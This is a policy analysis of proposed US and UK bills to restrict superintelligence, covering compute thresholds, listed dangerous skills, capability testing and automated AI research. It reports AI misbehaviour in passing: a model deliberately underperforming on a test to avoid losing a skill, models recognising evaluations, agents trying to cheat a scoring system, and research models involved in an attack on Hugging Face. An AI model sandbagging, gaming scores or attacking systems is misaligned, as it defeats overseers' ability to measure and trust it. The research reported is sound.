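The White House has meanwhile made the word "superintelligence" less precise. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". He had directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech he promised to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". Common Dreams inferred from his remarks that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning.

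Other public bodies use the older meaning of "superintelligence". In a July memo for state lawmakers, the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) described three stages of AI: narrow AI, which includes speech recognition, then AGI, then artificial superintelligence. Trump's terminology would class speech recognition as super intelligence as well.

His instruction cannot change a statute. Title 15 of the US Code defines "artificial intelligence", and only Congress can amend that definition. The North Dakota memo also cites this provision. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, judges would start from the bill's definition, whatever the White House called other software.

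The new usage could still cause trouble where a definition is unclear. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. The law defined "chemical weapon" very broadly, but the Supreme Court also considered the phrase's ordinary meaning and decided that Congress had not intended to cover her conduct. A developer charged over a borderline model might similarly argue that nobody would ordinarily call it superintelligence. That argument would be harder to make if thousands of federal documents used the term for every chatbot.

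The confusion could also help a defendant. American courts sometimes excuse people who relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful. A general promise to encourage "super intelligence" is probably too vague to count as such an assurance, but an agency letter approving a company's "super intelligence" project might count if it was sent after a ban became law. Drafters can avoid most of this problem by giving the prohibited systems a name that isn't used for anything else, and by stating that the terms used in other federal documents do not affect the definition.

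## Computing power as a legal trigger

A developer can't know before training whether a model will be able to defeat a government, but it can estimate fairly accurately how much arithmetic the training will take. Many drafters therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The main laws and bills set the threshold at either 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26 FLOP.

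The higher figure comes from an October 2023 executive order, in which President Biden required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept using the number. Some campaigners wanted an absolute limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI above an agreed amount of computation, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine such limits with tracking AI chips.

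### Estimating the computation

The standard estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations.

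For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above a threshold of 10^25 operations and well below one of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was almost exactly this size, and Meta reported a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

An outsider can check such a figure against the hardware. Meta said that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran at about 40% of its advertised top speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two methods agree to within a fifth, which is accurate enough unless a model is very close to the legal threshold.

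A regulator can still get the wrong total from the formula by using the wrong N. Many recent models activate only some of their weights for each token, and N should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the lower threshold.

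Computation also appeals to drafters because large amounts of it are hard to obtain and hide. On the same assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Few organisations can do this, and those that can need a large data centre or a cloud company's help. A law with a high threshold therefore affects almost no universities or start-ups.

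Computation is an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used more than 60 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, and GPT-4 was far more capable. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained the more capable GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, because the company had found better returns in the later stages of training.

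### What happens above each line

| Law or bill | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | In force | Presumption of "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | The developer must publish safety information at release and report critical incidents; those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
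| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | Not passed | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 10^25 or more | In committee | An immediate pause; later, a federal charter and approval before deployment |

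*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary for the Sanders-Casar bill's figure. Landes gives the figure as "more than" 10^25, but no developer can measure its total precisely enough for the difference in wording to matter. According to Stan, the new department would have to be fully staffed before the pause could end.

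The developer of the model with 400 billion parameters would therefore have very different duties under these laws. It would have none under California's SB 53, and under Hawley's bill it could release the model without a federal test. In the European Union, it would have to notify the Commission and manage the model's risks. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, it would have to stop work.

Hawley and Blumenthal chose the higher threshold, but their bill imposes a strict duty above it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers above the threshold would have to submit their models for testing before marketing them. Giving a model away wouldn't avoid this, because the bill treats open-source release as deployment, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill also covers companies that have only started a training run above the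 threshold.

Sanders and Casar chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which AI companies passed years ago. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the pause would cover models that needed no more computation than GPT-4. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. The threshold leaves room for specialised scientific models, since AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP, but much less room for general-purpose models. By June 2025, Epoch had already identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, though only a few above 10^26, including xAI's Grok 3.

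Those counts are certainly too low for late 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows the exact figure because most leading developers keep their totals secret. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also expected each year to add more models than the last. A regulator could hold detailed discussions with the developers of five models, but would need a much larger staff to do the same for 200.

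### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, for example through better network designs and cleaner data. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it has fallen tenfold is:

t = 1 / log₁₀(g) years

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold each year, the same reduction would take 1.3 years. A developer could then stay below the Sanders-Casar threshold while building a model that would previously have crossed the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold.

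The rate at which AI algorithms are becoming more efficient is uncertain. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition had halved every 16 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Amodei guessed in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

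| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |

These studies mostly measure how well a model predicts text or labels pictures, which isn't what legislators are worried about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many tests of ability into one scale and found somewhat faster improvement than earlier work had. In one case, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Meta's Llama 3.1, used less than a tenth of the computation and beat Llama on most of the tests in DeepSeek's comparison. But Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design for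 Llama, so part of the gap came from techniques that other developers already had.

There is also evidence that algorithmic progress is slower for small models. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested the main innovations since 2012 one at a time and found that most made little difference at small scale. Much of the total gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that gain grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, the fast rates may hold at 10^26 but not at 10^23, and a developer trying to stay far below a legal threshold would find it harder than the table suggests.

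Growing budgets cause the opposite problem. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch found in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) that developers were rapidly increasing the size of their largest training runs. A threshold that only the most advanced models cross in one year will cover ordinary commercial models a few years later. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss more models with dangerous abilities while also covering more harmless products.

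### What the count misses

The formula C = 6ND covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and omits reinforcement learning. Suppose the model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and then learns from all of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes six, so this stage adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly half as much as the first stage used.

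Some developers use far more computation than that for reinforcement learning. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run this stage for Grok 4 at the same scale as the first. A law that counted only the first stage would miss about half the computation used to train such a model. Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to predict, because developers don't know how many attempts a model will need or how long each will be.

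Even a complete count of the computing power used in training may not reflect a large gain in ability. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that this extra training cost $294,000, about 5% of the reported cost of V3's main training run. R1 scored 80% on a difficult American mathematics competition, up from 39% for V3. If V3 had been just below a legal threshold for computing power, R1 would probably have been below it too.

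Developers can also improve results without more training by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle set than the one it later gave Astra. The model scored 75.7% with a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The amount of computation used to train it was the same both times, so a law based on that amount would treat both results as coming from an identical system.

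Distillation is a more obvious way around a threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size directly with reinforcement learning, it scored 47%. The distilled model benefited from all the computation behind R1, but almost none of that would appear in its own total.

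The count also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model are running. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board had run on a model with 400 billion parameters and produced 50 tokens a second without a break for five days, the group would have used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what it took to train the model. A legislature could set a separate limit on computation for running models, but a limit low enough to cover a group like this would also cover a great deal of ordinary business use.

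A computing threshold can also miss small specialised models. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave this as a reason for vetoing an earlier bill in September 2024, warning that such models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties. Biden's order had partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

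### Moving the line, or using it as a filter

Legislators can let a regulator change the computing threshold. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission this power and lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to use it. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

It isn't obvious whether the regulator should raise or lower the threshold, though. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, and the growing number of ordinary models above it is a reason to raise it. Lowering it also gradually makes computation a less useful measure, because more developers can reach the threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days, which many universities and small companies could afford at a rental cost of roughly $1.4 million. A regulator that kept lowering the threshold for several years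 to match efficiency gains would have to monitor thousands of projects, most of them harmless.

Kumar and Manning considered a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is a manageable number. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run. The rule would also release older models from supervision as bigger ones appeared, even if the older ones could still help someone build a weapon.

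The gaps in the count are easier to close, at least in the text of a law. California includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes in its total. The recitals that guide interpretation of the EU's Act also mention the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which covers some distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and directly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

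Drafters could also base a threshold on spending. *The Frontier Act* (Trahan's office, 2026), the text of a House bill from July, defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A threshold based on such a definition would be harder to avoid by moving work from one stage of training to another, but a company that spent more on security and safety testing would be more likely to cross it.

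Heim and Koessler make the best case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They think training compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve attention, because a regulator can measure it early and check it independently, but they don't think it shows how dangerous a model is. They would require a developer above the threshold to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine what happens next.

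The EU AI Act mostly uses its compute threshold to select models for closer scrutiny. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its abilities or number of users. Mistakes in either direction are therefore fairly easy to correct. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also uses a threshold to select models for testing, but it would delay a harmless model more because the test has to come before release.

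During the pause, Sanders and Casar would require any company above 10^25 FLOP to stop work whatever its tests showed, and people who violated the pause could go to prison. Supporters can reasonably argue that the pause is temporary and that a computing threshold is easier to enforce in an emergency than a judgment about capabilities. That defence is strongest if the department opens quickly. If it took two years, companies could build models below the threshold that matched those trained with 10^26 FLOP when the pause began, and only the bill's separate restrictions on dangerous abilities could stop them.

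## Dangerous capabilities and automated AI research as targets

The British bill, drafted by ControlAI, depends on such restrictions even more than the American one does. It defines three kinds of "precursor" that could bring superintelligence closer: resources, skills and research aims. The rules on computing power, the listed resource, mostly concern suppliers' records, but a developer could go to prison for breaking the rules on skills or research aims.

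### The four listed skills

Under section 5, a skill counts as a precursor if greater proficiency in it is a reasonable sign that a system is approaching superintelligence and the home secretary has listed it in regulations. The draft requires the home secretary to list four such skills.

| Skill | What the system can do independently | Ordinary system that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computers or networks | A tool that tests a company's defences by breaking in |
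| Manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm | A companion chatbot that cuts a user off from friends |
| Acquiring money | Obtain or control assets, credit or income sufficient to buy services or other resources | A trading program |
| High-risk technology | Design, produce, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to the public, including weapons and some vehicles | An agent that designs drones |

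A system has a skill "independently" when the people involved play only a nominal part, or only supply resources and follow the system's instructions. If a terrorist directs the work, a chatbot that helps would therefore not meet this definition, however useful its help.

Some of the definitions are very broad. The money skill has no minimum sum, so an agent that runs a small online shop and pays for its own web hosting might qualify. The definition of manipulation is narrower than it first looks. It excludes persuading people to do things that the European Convention protects as free expression, so it might not cover a system that talked millions of people into campaigning for a would-be dictator.

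### How ordinary progress could become an offence

Section 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitation includes any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill. A company that deliberately trains a model to hack better therefore commits the same offence as one that sets out to build superintelligence, even if the model is fairly weak.

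Most developers don't need to aim for hacking ability to get it. Anthropic wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is unsurprising, because finding and repairing a flaw in a program involves much of the work of exploiting it.

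Suppose a company in London trains its next coding model by rewarding it for repairing programs, and tests then show that the model has also become better at breaking into networks. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company intended this, but could charge it with recklessness. Section 8 would create a presumption of substantial risk because a listed skill had materially improved, so the prosecutor would only have to show that the company had handled that risk unreasonably. A developer could hardly claim to be surprised by the link between coding and hacking now that Anthropic has published its account of Mythos Preview.

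The company's best protection would be to follow the precautions that section 13 requires the home secretary to prescribe. These must include filtering the training data and making sure that training does not reward behaviour that builds a listed skill. Developers must also manage related abilities that are likely to carry over to a listed skill. Programming is the obvious example for hacking, so a strict home secretary could in effect limit how good a model may become at writing software.

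The draft offers some protection against this by requiring the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. The home secretary must also explain to Parliament why the precautions restrict no more than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months. But following the precautions is not a complete defence. A court would also consider any extra steps the company took, but not steps meant to manage the dangers of superintelligence once it exists. Many safeguards companies now use, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and limiting who can use it, seem closer to managing those dangers than to preventing superintelligence.

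Whether the British bill would stop frontier development in Britain therefore depends largely on regulations that nobody has written. If the home secretary prescribed light precautions, companies could continue much as before, with some legal risk. Strict precautions could end work on general coding models without Parliament voting on that.

### The American list

The Sanders-Casar bill restricts "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, the term covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill names six. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including deployment inside a company. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking. According to Roll Call, the list also includes a system's capacity to help design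 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

The British draft mainly forbids improving a dangerous capability, whereas the American bill forbids having a system with one. A British company could keep using an old model that is good at hacking, as long as it did not improve the model. An American company would have to withdraw the model or remove the ability, and a person who had downloaded it might be breaking the law by keeping it. The American bill also covers a model that only gives a person "uplift" in designing a weapon, which the British draft would exclude because it requires the model to act independently.

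In the summary from Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but developers don't yet know how to remove them reliably. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested several methods for making a model forget facts. When they retrained the models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others, which suggests that most of the knowledge had remained in the models.

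"Deceive humans" is probably the loosest item on the American list. It could cover Pluribus, a 2019 poker program that bluffs professional players. A court would presumably decide that bluffing at poker could not lead to superintelligence, but nearly every chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

### Testing for a dangerous skill

A developer or regulator checks whether a model has a listed skill by running a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do a specified dangerous task. Britain's AI Security Institute has built one for hacking, in which an attacker must take over a simulated company network that is cut off from real ones. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Evaluators give the model tools and an instruction, let it work until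 it finishes or reaches a fixed token limit, and count the steps it completed.

The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

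The success rate doubled, but with so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. Fisher's exact test measures how easily. The two versions succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, those 9 successes would fall between the two groups of ten at random, and the test gives the probability of a gap of three or more. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability is:

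p = 2 × [C(10,3)C(10,6) + C(10,2)C(10,7) + C(10,1)C(10,8) + C(10,0)C(10,9)] / C(20,9)

p = 2 × 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good versions would therefore produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time. Scientists conventionally want that figure to be below 5%. With 3 successes for the earlier version, the later one would have needed 9 out of 10 to meet that standard.

This doesn't show that the model had stayed the same, because ten attempts per version is a weak test. If the versions' true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference at the 5% level only about one time in eight.

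Under section 13, an improvement is "material" if an expert, on the evidence reasonably available, would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. The section doesn't mention statistics. An expert could add that the later version was the first model to complete the institute's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. On all this evidence, most experts would probably say that the model had improved, and they would probably be right. But an English jury has to be sure before it convicts, and the 32-step results alone shouldn't be enough for that.

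A regulator would need many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, it would need roughly 50 attempts by each version. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% with the same probability would take more than 350 attempts by each version. Counting completed steps as well as full takeovers would provide more information per run. A regulator should also test on several networks, since a model might be unusually good at one.

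It would also have to set the rules before testing. A company that compares 20 pairs of equally good versions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^20). The draft also doesn't specify which earlier model a new one should be compared with. If each version is compared only with the last, a developer could make a large improvement in small steps, none of them material. Comparing every version with a fixed reference model would prevent this.

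### What tests can miss

A low score may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested models on the same 32-step network with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill. A company that wanted a reassuring result could test its model with a small token budget, and a regulator comparing two models must give them the same budget and tools.

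Tests can also overstate the danger. The institute's simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Success there shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could take over the network of a bank or an intelligence agency.

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it.

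A model's ability to recognise a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test along with a document explaining that high scorers would have the skill removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers had planted the document, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But both bills would create a similar incentive in real life, for developers as well as models. A company that must avoid measured improvements has a reason to train its model to score badly, which is easier than training one that lacks the skill.

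Even a perfect test couldn't separate attack from defence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain widely used software so they could find and fix flaws before criminals used them. The British definition would cover such a tool even when the software's owner had agreed to the search, because it concerns what a system can do, and the same model could gain "unauthorised" access by attacking an owner who had not agreed. The developer's good intentions would not excuse it, and the draft gives ministers no power to exempt defensive projects. The draft also binds the government, so Britain's own cyber defenders would face the same ban.

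### Automated AI research

The draft treats automated AI research differently, as a "precursor accelerant", meaning a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Section 6 requires the home secretary to list it, and section 14 makes it an offence to pursue it intentionally. A prosecutor would not have to show that any model had improved, so having too few test runs would not be a problem.

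The draft bans work aimed at enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development to a substantial extent. Its examples of research and development include choosing hypotheses, training models, generating data and designing chips. A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the work, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. A system may therefore choose the method as long as a person approves it in advance.

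Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it uses AI in its own research. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. That figure alone does not settle anything under section 6, because it does not show who chose the designs. The document's description of engineering is more informative. It says people still supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". In research, Claude could match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals.

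In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number. Humans supervised the work, but that might mean they approved each plan or only watched for trouble, and the draft treats those very differently.

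| Activity | Under the British draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes code to a design that an engineer has approved | Allowed | A person specified the method |
| Claude runs an experiment that a researcher has fully specified | Allowed | Claude doesn't choose the method |
| Claude proposes ten experiments, and a researcher approves one before it starts | Allowed | Approval comes in advance |
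| An engineer gives Claude a goal and reviews the finished code | Unclear | Claude chose the method before anyone approved it, but a court might count the review as approval for the next stage |
| Claude "leads" a project under human supervision | Unclear | It depends on whether the supervisor approves each stage beforehand |
| A program searches for faster algorithms, using a score that people have set | Unclear | People chose the goal and the search procedure, but not the designs it tries |
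| Claude chooses experiments, runs them and decides what to try next, all overnight | **Banned** | Nobody approves the later stages |
| A company sets out to build AI that can design its own successor without people | **Banned** | The aim itself is an offence |

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a real search program that rewrites code, keeps the versions that score best and repeats the process. The system sped up one part of the software used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Such a system works by trying thousands of versions, so it would be useless if a person had to approve each one.

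The ban on the aim itself would cover some projects that companies openly advertise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI did that work in Britain and meant the system to choose its own experiments, it would commit an offence even if the project failed.

### Measuring the speed-up

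The American bill uses a different test for automated research, which is whether a system can "automate or greatly accelerate" the work. The sponsors have described something narrower. In the release carried by the Orlando Advocate, Casar spoke of AI developing new AI "instead of humans". He also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams explained as models building better versions of themselves without human input. Reason notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and is not defined. A system that made human researchers three times as fast might well be illegal under the bill, even though it would not replace them.

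The best evidence on how much AI is accelerating AI research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

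Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable. A defendant could reasonably deny it at 1.3 times, while a prosecutor would have a good case at 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's own estimate could also be too high, since it relies on tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

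A court would find it hard to assess the risk from the published evidence. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. A regulator would need the legal power to see the removed evidence in private, and it shouldn't rely on a company's own conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

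The British test is easier to apply because it depends on who approved what and when, and companies can keep records of that. But it might allow much of the acceleration that METR found. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. As long as people approved each stage in advance, Anthropic could have doubled its pace in London without breaking section 14.

Approval could also become a formality, with a manager approving 200 research plans in a morning without understanding any of them. For the listed skills, section 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 has no such wording. Adding it would be simple and perhaps the most useful change to this part of the draft.

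### Would a ban stop the right work?

Supporters of a ban on automated AI research want to prevent an intelligence explosion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict years of progress within months once AI agents do the research. A regulator that reviews its rules every six months could not keep up. Requiring people to approve the work would also slow it enough that someone might notice a problem. This rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on a skill that any coding model might pick up, because it would apply to a small number of companies whose projects need a lot of computing power.

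The danger may be fairly close. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

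Critics can reply that the ban would cover far more than an intelligence explosion. Section 6 has no minimum size, so it would apply to a university student who leaves an agent to improve a small program for spotting tumours in scans. The American version has a similar problem because it bans systems based on what they can do. A hospital that used a capable coding model only to fix its billing software would still be deploying a prohibited system.

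Drafters could answer much of this objection by limiting the ban to research on models above a compute threshold. The ban would then miss some dangerous work, because researchers often try an idea on small models before large ones, but it would not cover the student or most university laboratories. They could also let a person approve a whole family of experiments in advance, with limits on cost and on what the agent may change. That would allow most automated searches without letting an agent choose its own research agenda.

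Safety research is harder to protect. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes giving nine Claude agents the problem of how a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's results and the strong model's full ability. The agents, choosing their own ideas and experiments, closed 97%. Their best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a full-size model, and some agents tried to cheat the scoring. Even so, many safety researchers want more of this kind of work, and section 14 would almost certainly ban it.

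An exemption for safety work would be easy to abuse, because the same research often makes models more useful. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress and thought Republicans might support it, Reason reported. Such a bill would have to specify whether an AI agent may run its own experiments to make AI safer, and who decides whether that purpose is genuine.

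## Voluntary audits and executive powers in the United States

As of early December 2026, none of these bills was law, and no federal statute written for AI required developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. The Trump administration has still influenced which models companies release and when, usually by asking companies to act and at least once by ordering them to.

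### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, uses classified benchmarks to test how well models can hack. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and a developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners" that the government helps choose, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*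 (2026).

A company that declines breaks no law and faces no penalty under the order. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria look narrow because the benchmarks measure only hacking. A model that is very good at automating AI research could fall outside the order, although this may be rare, since hacking ability tends to come with coding ability.

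The order would probably not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face either. The period of government access to a model is set by its release date, and OpenAI was still testing the research models involved. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires that a person acted intentionally or knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack anyone.

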